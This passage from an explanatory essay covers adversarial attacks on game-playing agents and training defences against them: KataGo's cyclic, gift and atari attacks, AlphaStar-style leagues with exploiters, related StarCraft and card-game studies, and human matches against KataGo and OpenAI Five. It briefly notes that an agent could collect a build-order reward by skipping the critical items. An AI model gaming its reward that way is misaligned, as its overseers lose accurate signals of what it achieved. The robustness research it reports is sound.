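Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original attacker, saved before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The new attacker won 91% of its games against KataGo at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they estimate this network becomes superhuman. Its training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

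They called the result the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. The attack uses the positional superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. It works as follows:

1. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo adds a stone that leaves two of its stones open to capture.
2. The attacker captures both stones.
3. KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but doing so would recreate an earlier position, so the rule forbids it.
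4. One of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life, which is a disaster for KataGo.

Giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the superko rule. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. But it may have lacked examples in which superko decides the game, because the rule rarely makes a difference.

The gift attack does much worse than the cyclic attacks when KataGo uses more visits, presumably because the exchange takes only a few moves and a deeper search can reach the end of it.

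### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's ring training made up a tiny share of the games, and someone had to collect the positions by hand. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried a more intensive and automatic method. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker, and improved the two in turn.

In each of nine rounds, the victim played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. By comparison, Wu had first started 0.08% of games from ring positions. When the victim stopped improving, the researchers fine-tuned the attacker against it until the attacker won most of its games or reached its computing limit.

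Using 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had trained against. But it rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers play Go badly, and it still lost when it used very little search.

With at least 16 visits, the victims usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds as well, because their training data still included those games. So they could still handle the old rings but could not apply what they had learned to new ones. This differs from the forgetting of earlier lessons that one LessWrong commenter had suggested might happen in a network.

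The final attacker won 42% of its games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. It surrounded a very small group with the ring, while other attackers preferred different shapes and sizes. Tseng and colleagues describe these differences as subtle to a person and say they hardly change how difficult the defence is, but each variation was largely a new problem for the victims.

The defence seemed to succeed in three of the nine rounds, because the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the victims they had trained to beat. But the final attacker beat those victims even when they used a lot of search, so the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. If the experiment had ended after round six, the victim would have looked much safer than it was.

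The researchers then trained a new attacker against the final victim, without access to any of the intermediate victims. They started it from the same early network as the gift attack. That network could not yet build rings, but the attacker learned to build them during training. They named it the atari attack because it leaves many of its stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move, while it forms a long ring.

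The atari attack, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the victim, won 81% of its games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4% and had stopped improving. Another new attacker, which started from the finished cyclic attack, found another kind of ring and also failed against deep search. The original attack had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visit counts, so the nine rounds made the program harder to beat. How much harder depends on the attack, since the final attacker from the nine rounds still won often at sixteen times as many visits.

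Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The final attacker's training still used only 26% as much computation as the final victim's, because the victim's total includes KataGo's original training. If the 26% includes all nine rounds of attack, the nine rounds of defence used less than 2% of the victim's total.

Learning to resist a known attack therefore takes little computation, but finding enough different attacks to learn from takes much more. The attacker's task is easier because it needs only one weakness that the defender has missed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way to find attacks would let a program train against many more of them. They also suggest methods that train a population of strategies.

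### Replacing the network

KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. Wu's explanation of how KataGo miscounts the liberties of a ring depends on this. However, Wu says in the Go Magic interview that one of the first improvements was a way to combine information from the whole board within a single layer. Information combined in this way still doesn't necessarily show which stones are connected in a ring.

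A vision transformer can combine information from all points on the board within one layer, so it does not have to pass counts along a chain of stones. Wu wrote in the LessWrong discussion, before anyone had tried a transformer, that one might or might not have less trouble with rings.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer only on games it played against itself, so it could not learn the weakness from a convolutional program's games. Training took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor. The program beat professionals in two games out of three, and *Adversarial policies in Go* places it just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits.

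A fine-tuned version of the original cyclic attacker won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% at 512 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11×11, so the size of the full board can't fully explain its errors.

The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional network. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether a lack of experience with rings causes it, because the transformer's self-play games probably contained very few rings too. The transformer also trained with about a twenty-eighth of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated for KataGo, and the researchers accept that a much deeper transformer might avoid the problem.

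The type of network may still affect how serious the weakness is. Tseng and colleagues cite a study in which a hybrid of the two designs handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but still made mistakes. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says that a network with only six blocks has too few layers to take in the whole board at once, and may be unusually weak in fights between very large groups.

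### Weighing the explanations

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play explores too little, so that a program can settle on a method of judging groups that works well when it plays itself but fails on rings. This fits the transformer result and Wu's finding that three independently trained programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, also badly misjudge rings.

Narrow self-play can explain how the weakness arose, but it is less clear why the weakness survived after Wu and the researchers added rings to the training. One possible reason is that the added training was also narrow. KataGo's positions came from a small number of known attacks, and each round of the longer experiment used a single attacker. Nobody has yet trained a Go program on a very wide variety of rings, so this explanation is untested.

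Another explanation is that networks learn simple rules that work for ordinary groups and fail for rings. In the Go Magic interview, Wu gives the example of eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. To judge an eye in the middle of the board, players often check the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is usually false, meaning it will not protect the group. But in a shape called the two-headed dragon, the group forms a loop, and two eyes that look false by this rule keep it alive. This surprises people at first, but most understand it once someone explains it.

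A network could therefore be miscounting eyes, liberties or both. According to a comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the two errors should lead to different predictions. Groups with two or more eyes almost always live in the training data, so a network that counts too many eyes should predict with near certainty that the group is safe. A group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and the opposing groups are secure, so predictions should be less consistent when a network counts too many liberties.

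The transformer result counts against the idea that only convolutional networks learn such rules. A transformer could still learn a different rule that fails in the same positions, because any rule that works in more than 99.9% of games will lose the program very few games during training.

The broadest explanation is that deep learning in general produces this kind of weakness. Wu says that people can often understand a concept after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation. The nine rounds of training support this, since the victims learned to handle one kind of ring after another without learning to handle rings in general. But the programs in these experiments all learned mainly through AlphaZero-style self-play, so the results don't show whether the weakness comes from deep learning or from self-play. If a network trained in another way could handle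 unfamiliar rings, that would be strong evidence against the general explanation.

The evidence best fits a combination of scarce data and poor generalization. Rings were so rare in training that KataGo gained little from learning how they work, and a little practice fixed many of its mistakes. But the network learned from each example about only a narrow range of similar positions, so an attacker could always find other rings.

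### KataGo in late 2026

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved, because the network still misjudges some combinations of ring and surrounding groups.

KataGo has since adopted transformer networks. The first official version to support them came out on July 29, 2026, and the main training run began switching its self-play to them in late August. KataGo's developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, whereas Tseng and colleagues had found their transformer weaker than a convolutional network that used the same amount of computation. In mid-November, a transformer was both the newest network in the run and the strongest with a reliable rating. The developers had reported in September that training problems were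 probably holding the transformers back.

These ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they are a poor guide to how a network would do against an attacker that builds rings. *Extra Networks* warns that a popular network trained privately in 2024 may lack some of the later fixes for blind spots.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the new transformers on ring positions. Such a test would be informative because Tseng and colleagues' transformer had no special practice with rings, while the KataGo networks that had such practice were convolutional. If the new networks still train on ring positions, they are the first to combine both defences. The most recent KataGo network with published results against a trained cyclic attacker dates from May 2024.

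## Changing who is in the StarCraft training league

In the Go experiments, each round of retraining used a single attacker. Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a population of strategies instead. DeepMind had already done this on a large scale in 2019 with its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar. Researchers can add a type of agent to such a population, or league, then train again and compare the results. This tests the effect of training opponents more directly than attacking a finished program does.

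StarCraft players gather resources, construct buildings, train armies and fight in real time. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. A player loses when all their buildings are gone. Players see only what is near their own units and buildings, so they must scout to find out what the opponent is planning. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

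### Why random exploration fails

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that has learned to fight with ground units. To use air units well, it would have to construct the right buildings, produce the units and control them skilfully, in a precise sequence spread over thousands of steps. If it builds air units but controls them badly, it wins less often than before, so training steers it back to ground units.

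This is the same difficulty as with the five-move line in an earlier example, but with thousands of steps. It also affects defense, because if none of the training opponents learn to use air units, the program gets no practice defending against them.

### Learning from human games

AlphaStar's designers dealt with this by training a network to imitate human play, first from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 wins by much stronger players. The resulting agent could build every unit in the game.

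Reinforcement learning then improved on this imitation agent, and human games guided that stage in three ways. All agents started from the imitation agent, and they received a penalty when their action probabilities moved away from its probabilities. The main agents, which the league exists to make strong, also practised human build orders, the sequences in which players produce buildings and units. Training picked a recorded game at random and sometimes rewarded the agent for matching the first 20 buildings and units in that game's build order and the types of unit that appeared later.

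Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each step in a smaller experiment with one race, one map and no exploiters. The ratings below are read off their published chart, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "Very Easy" bot scores 418.

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation agent | 1,020 |
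| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with sampled human build orders as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent did worse than the Very Easy bot. Reinforcement learning that started from imitation of human play added only 84 points to imitation alone. A penalty for straying from human play added another 380, so staying close to human play throughout training mattered more than starting from it.

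The experiment stopped after 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of the number each AlphaStar agent took in full training, so it doesn't show that a program could never learn StarCraft from scratch.

### The three types of agent

The full league trained three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters for 44 days, with equal numbers for each race. Agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves as new players, and the league grew to almost 900 players. The three types of agent differed in which opponents they faced, when they added a copy, and how often they were reset to the imitation agent.

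| Agent | Opponents | When it adds a frozen copy | Return to the imitation agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, plus their past versions while it wins less than 20% of games | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
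| League exploiter | All past players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | A quarter of the time |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. New responses keep joining the pool, as in the double oracle algorithm. Four billion steps of training took about a day.

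Choosing past players at random would waste many games on opponents that the agent always beats. Vinyals and colleagues therefore used prioritised fictitious self-play, which selects opponent B with probability

f(w_B) / Σ_C f(w_C),

where w_C is the agent's current chance of beating opponent C, and the sum runs over all candidates. The usual choice was f(w) = (1 − w)ᵖ, which favours the hardest opponents, and a larger p favours them more strongly. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used f(w) = w(1 − w), which favours evenly matched opponents, because an agent learns little from losing every game.

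Suppose a main agent wins 99% of its games against 899 past players but only 30% against one exploiter. If opponents were chosen uniformly at random, it would meet the exploiter in about one game in 900, and could ignore it with little effect on its overall win rate. With p = 2, each opponent is weighted by (1 − the agent's win rate against it)², so the exploiter takes up about 84% of these games. The agent therefore practises against rare but dangerous strategies, but only if some player in the league already uses them.

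### How much the exploiters helped

To test the value of exploiters, the researchers trained leagues with and without them, again using one race and one map. The table gives values from the published chart. Relative population performance compares two leagues by taking from each the mixture of agents that the other can exploit least, then averaging the results when these mixtures play each other.

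| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both types of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Both types of exploiter improved results on both measures, which is good evidence that the choice of training opponents affects robustness. But neither measure covers strategies that no agent in the experiments played. The performance score uses only agents from the leagues. The rating comes from games against a fixed test group that included 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training, so it may favour agents that trained against similar exploiters.

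An agent with a high rating can also have weaknesses against opponents it has already met. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and prioritised past opponents. But its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other methods.

The full league also contained many non-transitive results. In games between Protoss agents, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The main agents were successive versions of one agent, so their fairly consistent ranking isn't surprising.

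The exploiters also improved small details of AlphaStar's play. Rock Paper Shotgun's *we spoke to google about their ai* describes a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug a planned gap in a defensive wall of buildings. Vinyals credited this to reinforcement learning and "especially" the exploiters. Human players also plug gaps this way, so the exploiters led AlphaStar to a technique people already knew.

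### Held-out opponents and the limits of human play

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 held-out opponents, and the agents' results improved steadily during training. The researchers had trained each opponent, without exploiters, to follow a hand-picked human strategy, such as attacking early with flying units. The main agents had never met these opponents, but they had practised human build orders throughout training. The test therefore shows that they became better at handling human strategies, including unusual ones, but it reveals little about how they would handle strategies that people do not use.

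The league's exploiters started from human play and often returned to it, so the league probably produced few such strategies and could have missed weaknesses that depend on them. The penalty for leaving human play seems to have applied to the exploiters too. This is an inference, since the researchers did not measure how far the exploiters strayed from human play.

Some evidence points the other way. Exploiters tried new combinations of units much faster than the main agents did, and a league exploiter that avoided being reset could drift further from human play over several rounds. Nearly a million human games also cover a wide range of strategies.

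A direct test would be to train an attacker from a random start, as Wang and colleagues did in Go. A win with a strategy unlike anything people play would confirm the inference. If the attacker failed, we would learn little, because an agent trained without human games couldn't even match the Very Easy bot.

### When exploiters stop winning

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust, but it could also mean the exploiters were getting worse at finding weaknesses. Two teams at Tencent found evidence of the latter when they rebuilt the league with far less computation.

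Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, trained only on games between Zerg players and produced new games at about one seventy-third of AlphaStar's rate. When they copied AlphaStar's league, the main agent settled within a few days, in several repetitions, on one of two early attacks: a rush with Zergling units or a push with Roach units. The whole league also used few types of unit.

Han and colleagues suspected that the agents were exploring too little. The rules for resetting exploiters made this worse. Giving each exploiter as many training steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days per round, but with shorter rounds the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, which was never reset.

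They therefore added new types of exploiter. One type, the specific exploiter, starts from an imitation agent with extra training on human games that feature a particular unit or strategy. There were six such starting points, including one for rushing the opponent with workers. Another type, the adaptive evolutionary exploiter, continues from an earlier exploiter that wins 20–50% of its games against the main agent, if there is one, and otherwise starts over. Exploiters in that range are slightly weaker than the main agent but can still exploit some weakness in it.

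In week-long comparisons that gave both leagues the same total computation, the new exploiters used a much wider range of units, and the main agents trained against them were stronger than those from the copied league. But the added variety again came from human games, because the researchers had chosen the six starting points from common human strategies.

Han and colleagues also found that tying the main agent to their imitation of human play, which was weaker than AlphaStar's, slowed the agent's progress. For the last 15 days of a 57-day run, they added a penalty that kept each agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier, and the agents improved much faster. Staying close to human play helped AlphaStar a lot, so the benefit depends on how good the imitation is.

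The final TStarBot-X agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players. Two of the four played Zerg although they specialised in other races. None of the four played more than 13 games, so they had little chance to find a consistent weakness.

### Exploiters with assigned strategies

In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues presented ROA-Star in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. In their copy of AlphaStar's league, the exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They thought free exploration had become too inefficient against such a strong opponent, so they assigned each exploiter a build order to pursue. They grouped similar build orders from 120,938 human games between Protoss players and chose 193 to cover the range.

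Some exploiters start from the latest main agent and refine a build order it already wins with often. Others start from the imitation agent and practise build orders that the main agent plays badly, in a direct attempt to fill coverage gaps.

An agent could earn AlphaStar's reward for matching a build order by making the common units and skipping the critical ones, so Huang and colleagues gave credit for each correct item only up to the first mistake. They also added a training signal that indicated which item the agent should have built. They tried both methods on six build orders that the main agent carried out badly. The exploiters never produced the final item with AlphaStar's reward, but with the new method they produced it in 50–80% of the games in which they had completed everything before it.

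This suggests that AlphaStar's league covered less of human play than its training data did. A build order could appear in the recorded games and repeatedly come up as a target without any agent learning to carry it out.

Huang and colleagues compared several leagues after five days of training, using each main agent's lowest win rate against the others. This was 6% for the AlphaStar copy. Giving exploiters random build orders raised it to 12%, and giving them selected ones raised it to 21%.

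After ten days, ROA-Star's main agent won an average of 84.1% of its games against all agents from both leagues, compared with 70.2% for the AlphaStar copy. Against their respective hardest opponents, ROA-Star's agent won 44% of its games and the copy won 1%, a weakness that the copy's average did not show.

Some of the improvement came from changing the agent itself rather than its opponents. ROA-Star also trains a network to predict the parts of the opponent's army and buildings that the agent cannot see, and rewards scouting that improves those predictions. Adding this feature to the AlphaStar copy without changing the exploiters raised its win rate against one strategy from 22% to 52%, so the copy had been losing partly because it didn't notice what its opponent was doing.

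The same problem may explain one of AlphaStar's best-known weaknesses. In a cannon rush, a player secretly builds armed towers near the opponent's base early in the game. According to Huang and colleagues, top players easily beat AlphaStar this way in its online games because it rarely scouted. Vinyals and colleagues name this human strategy as an example of those behind their held-out opponents. So AlphaStar could fail even against a strategy that humans already used, and its steady improvement against the held-out group did not mean that it could handle every strategy in that group.

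### ROA-Star against professionals

People can learn an opponent's weaknesses over repeated games, so Huang and colleagues asked three professionals to play ROA-Star 20 times each. The three ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world among Protoss players. They played in two sessions a week apart, could study recordings during the breaks, and were encouraged to try different methods. All games were Protoss against Protoss on the only map ROA-Star had trained on.

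ROA-Star won 12–8 against one player and tied 10–10 with the other two. Its win rate was high at first and fell as the players learned more about it. Huang and colleagues concluded that nobody had found a strategy that could beat it continually, which they saw as a sign of robustness. But ROA-Star led early against the two players it tied, so it lost most of the later games against them. The results don't show whether its win rate would have kept falling.

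ROA-Star also played two best-of-three matches against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player. It won the first 2–0 and lost the second 1–2. These five games show that it could compete at the highest level, but they were too few for herO to explore its weaknesses.

### Using the victim's own judgement

Other researchers have tried to make exploiters learn faster, so that a league can produce more of them. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the fact that an exploiter's victim already has a network that estimates how well it is doing. Besides the normal reward R, the exploiter receives a signal based on this estimate. Until the game ends, the total reward for a move is

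R − αγ maxₐ Q(s′, a),

where s′ is the next state, Q(s′, a) is the victim's estimate of its future reward if it takes action a there, γ is the usual discount and α sets the strength of the signal. The exploiter therefore does better when it reaches positions that the victim considers bad for itself, and doesn't have to wait until the end of the game to find out whether its moves worked.

Bairamian and colleagues tested the method in For Honor, a sword-fighting video game, with a league that used no human data. Each exploiter started from random settings and joined the league once it won 85% of its duels against the main agent. In 100 hours, the league produced 16 successful exploiters with the new reward and 13 with the ordinary one. The resulting main agent won between 66% and 80% of its duels against main agents from three other versions of the league. All four agents trained in much the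 same way, so we can infer little from these duels about how it would do against an unfamiliar opponent.

A league can thus work without human games if an agent that starts by playing randomly has some chance of discovering how to win. That is far easier in For Honor, which has 36 possible actions and short duels, than in StarCraft.

However, the method may be less useful for finding coverage gaps, because the victim's estimates are likely to be wrong there. KataGo's estimates showed it winning for most of the game while the adversary surrounded its ring of stones. An exploiter that relied on those estimates would have received a signal that it was losing until just before the capture.

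Bairamian and colleagues accept that the victim's estimates will be inaccurate, so they use a small α to keep the real result counting most. In the board game Connect 4, they deliberately used a victim with poor judgement. An exploiter that learned only from the victim's estimates failed, but one that also learned from the result of each game succeeded.

### Judging a league from outside

Most of these comparisons test agents against others from the same league or from closely related ones. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) compared such results with games against opponents from outside those leagues, using a two-player version of Exploding Kittens. In this card game, a player who draws the exploding card loses unless they hold a card that defuses it.

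Ananda Kumar trained agents with five recipes, all of which started them against fixed opponents and then increasingly matched them with frozen copies of themselves. Recipe A-plus differed from recipe A in a single setting, which restricted the choice of opponent to the fixed ones 40% of the time. Near the end of training, A-plus agents still played 58–60% of their games against fixed opponents, compared with about 30% for recipe B-grpo. B-grpo also used different teachers, whose play its agents learned to copy before joining the league. The study has no such figures for recipe A.

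The 20 highest-rated agents then played one another and four outsiders: a player that chose moves at random, a bot that followed hand-written rules, and two large language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The table shows three of the recipes.

| Recipe | Language models' score against it | Win rate against rule-based bot | Win rate against random player | Average place among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
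| A-plus | 7.3% | 97.3% | 93.9% | 17.7 |
| A | 14.8% | 95.4% | 89.7% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 11.6% | 93.2% | 89.6% | 5.4 |

A-plus did best of the five recipes against each of the four outsiders, but its three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th within the league. Someone who chose an agent by its league results would have rejected all three. Across the 20 agents, league rank was almost unrelated to results against the language models.

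Ananda Kumar suggests that agents that mostly play copies of themselves learn to beat opponents that play like them, while fixed opponents prepare them for other styles. The comparison between A and A-plus supports this, because they differ in only one setting. The change halved the language models' score, while the agent dropped fewer than four places in the league. Most of the league gap between A-plus and B-grpo must therefore have another cause, such as their different teachers.

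The evidence is still thin. Ananda Kumar ran each training recipe with only one random seed and did not test the explanation by varying the 40% setting. A-plus had also trained against the random player and the rule-based bot, so only the language models were new to it. Neither language model was a strong player, and Qwen3-30B won just half its games against random play. Beating weak opponents more often does not show that an agent can resist an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. The league's champion, a B-grpo agent, won 92.2% of its games against the language models, which is statistically level with the best A-plus agents, so strength within the league does not always come at the expense of strength against the language models.

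Other studies also find that results depend on the test opponents. *StarCraft+* (2025) reports that in small StarCraft battles, more varied training opponents usually improved results against the game's built-in bot. But in one scenario, agents trained only against that bot beat it every time, while agents with more varied opponents did slightly worse. *FootsiesGym* (2026) found that agents in a simple fighting game became more skilled during training but failed to keep a high win rate against a stationary opponent.

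A stricter test is to train a new exploiter against the finished agent, as in the attacks on KataGo. *Learning to Contest* (2026) did this for a sharing problem in which a free-rider tries to take more than its share. An unprotected group scores 6 for exploitability, where lower is better. Training against one fixed opponent reduced the score to between 1.90 and 2.24, and league training reduced it to between 1.20 and 1.51.

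League-trained agents did much worse in the fighting game Street Fighter. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning*, new exploiters learned to beat them about 94% of the time, and also beat agents trained by every other method tested. People could beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks.

*VGC-Bench* (2025) ran a similar test in competitive Pokémon. The researchers trained an exploiter against the highest-rated agent from each of four training conditions. After 3 million steps, every exploiter won nearly all its games. The exploiters began as imitations of human players, as AlphaStar's did, so even a search that starts from human play can find serious weaknesses in top-rated agents.

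## Matches between people and trained programs

Human opponents can also test a finished program. Public matches are natural experiments because their conditions vary for reasons unrelated to research. A match is more likely to expose a coverage gap if the players can study the program beforehand, play it again after finding something that works, and gain from moves that look odd or ugly, but public matches rarely offer all three.

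### AlphaStar's first matches

In December 2018, an early AlphaStar beat two StarCraft professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to nil each. All the games were Protoss against Protoss, although TLO specialised in another race. DeepMind announced the results on January 24, 2019, and MaNa beat AlphaStar in a live game the same day.

Korzekwa (2019) notes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that the two professionals faced a different agent in each of these 11 games. A weakness they noticed in one game might therefore not have existed in the next.

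Ten wins in a row are also too few to rule out frequent losses. A program that loses 26% of its games still has about a 5% chance of winning ten in a row (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

AlphaStar's speed may have made up for weak tactics. Korzekwa found that in every game it won against MaNa, it fought for at least one five-second period at nearly 500 actions per minute or more. It was unclear whether any professional exceeded 400–450 in combat. DeepMind attributed the wins to AlphaStar's decisions rather than its speed, noting that it averaged fewer actions per minute than either professional it played.

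MaNa won the January game by harassment, which means raiding a base with a small force to do damage and distract the opponent. He repeatedly flew in a few units by transport, and AlphaStar kept turning its main army back to chase them.

This agent was a prototype that had trained for only seven days. Unlike the December agents, it could see only about one screen of the map at a time, as people do. Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: trouble with the restricted view, too little training, or a flaw that all the agents shared and MaNa had learned to exploit.

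Korzekwa thinks the restricted view and the short training were mainly responsible. The prototype seemed to struggle when things happened on opposite sides of the map. Agents with about as much training as the prototype had lost 94% of their league games against the ones that beat MaNa in December.

However, DeepMind reported that agents with the restricted view were almost as strong in its internal ratings as those that saw the whole map. Those ratings came from games against league opponents, so they would not reflect a shared flaw if no league agent raided as MaNa did. Had MaNa tried the same raids against one of the December agents, it would have helped distinguish between the explanations.

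### Anonymous games on the ladder

Later in 2019, AlphaStar played on StarCraft's online ladder, a ranking system that matches players of similar strength. Players could choose whether to allow games against it, but most did not know when they were facing it because it used anonymous accounts. This version had a restricted view and could take at most 22 actions every five seconds. DeepMind reports that it ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster level with all three races.

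Because AlphaStar played anonymously, its opponents had every reason to play normally and protect their ranking. The result is therefore good evidence of AlphaStar's strength in ordinary games. But few people were trying to exploit it, and a player who found a weakness could not choose to face it again. Vinyals and colleagues say that these games did not measure how far people could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play.

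Some weaknesses appeared anyway. Players published recordings of opponents they believed to be AlphaStar, which never used control groups, the shortcuts that strong players use to select units. Some of the recordings may not show AlphaStar. Korzekwa describes these opponents trapping themselves in their own base with badly placed buildings and sticking to plans that weren't working. These mistakes don't require an unusual move by the opponent, so they look more like ordinary weakness than a coverage gap.

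After the ladder games, MaNa said that as a professional he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". Another professional, Kelazhur, called AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual" and questioned how many of StarCraft's possibilities professionals had explored. His reaction is some evidence that AlphaStar's league moved beyond human conventions, even though training penalised its agents for straying from human play.

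### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI gave the public a better opportunity to find a winning method and repeat it. Its program OpenAI Five learned by self-play to control all five members of a team in Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, and OpenAI then let anyone play against it online from April 18 to 21.

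By OpenAI's count, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five, which won 7,215 (99.4%) and lost 42, to 29 different teams. The games used only 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 playable characters, so players could not test the program on much of the full game.

Players knew they were facing a trained program, and a team that won could try the same approach again. Thirteen of the 42 wins went to teams that had already won. If every team had played equally often and had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, the expected number of repeat wins in the whole event would have been below one. The wins were therefore concentrated among certain teams, but these may simply have been more skilled or played more games.

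The counts alone cannot show whether those teams had found a coverage gap. The evidence would be much stronger if weaker teams had copied a winning team's method and started winning too.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. Shin played Black with a two-stone handicap, so he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. The Go teacher Nate Morse estimated in an interview with Lantz in *go lives* that this advantage was worth about 18 points.

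According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

Shin lost the first game on July 17, resigning after 245 moves according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子不敌KataGo，首局245手投子*, a machine-written news summary. KataGo had made a very unusual move near the start. Morse says Shin took this as a sign that the program would play to exploit him. He began too defensively, then felt he had to attack and started a fight in the centre.

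For the second game, on July 19, Shin planned to settle a large area early so that KataGo would have less room to catch up. He opened with the flying dagger, a complicated corner pattern that has caused trouble for some Go programs. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that he then survived a difficult fight in the middle of the game and won by 4.5 points after about 4 hours and 50 minutes.

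Shin won the deciding game on July 21 by 11.5 points in 221 moves. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that he had planned to avoid fights and secure territory. His attack at move 80 helped him build a large position from the top of the board to the centre, which he turned into territory. Shin told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, that he felt confident of winning before move 100.

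### Whether Shin found a coverage gap

KataGo had trained on hand-built positions from the flying dagger pattern, so Shin's advantage there does not suggest a coverage gap. Morse explains that Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers to the pattern. He could therefore play a long, difficult sequence accurately and fill a corner without giving KataGo a chance to gain much ground.

The scores also suggest that Shin did not need to exploit a gap in KataGo's training to win. At the start of the third game, a computer evaluation put him 18.5 points ahead. He won by 11.5, so KataGo gained seven points. By the same calculation, it gained 14 points in the second game. In a cyclic attack, by contrast, KataGo is far ahead until it loses the ring of stones.

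The two-stone handicap mattered a great deal. Shin told Kim that games against KataGo without a handicap were still too hard for people, and that he had chosen the two stones himself. If he had lost seven points to KataGo from a level start, he would have lost the game, although both sides would probably have played differently.

But professionals usually lose even with this handicap. The same computer evaluation gave Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start, but such estimates are for two players of roughly the program's strength. Morse says that FineArt, another strong Go program, wins about 90% of its two-stone games against professionals. A player with a 10% chance in each game would have only a 2.8% chance of winning at least two out of three.

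Shin's chances were probably better than that. He is much stronger than most professionals, and he had hours to think. The FineArt games are casual and allow one minute per move. With only three games, his true chance of winning each one could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%.

KataGo's settings may have helped him too. Its handicap mode, trained on games in which one side searches more positions than the other, chooses complicated moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. Morse believes the organisers had turned this mode off or down, although KataGo's strange opening in the first game had looked like a result of the mode.

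Without handicap mode, KataGo plays as if its opponent were equally strong. This is a limitation of self-play, but it isn't a coverage gap, because the program can judge every position correctly and still miss its best practical chance of a comeback.

KataGo was still superhuman under the 20-second limit. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the December 2023 network became superhuman at just 64 visits. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, another machine-written summary, says that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which can examine thousands of positions in 20 seconds.

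Even so, a little more strength could have changed a game decided by 4.5 points. Morse says people who ran KataGo for longer on their own computers found different moves during the second game, but that doesn't show those moves would have won.

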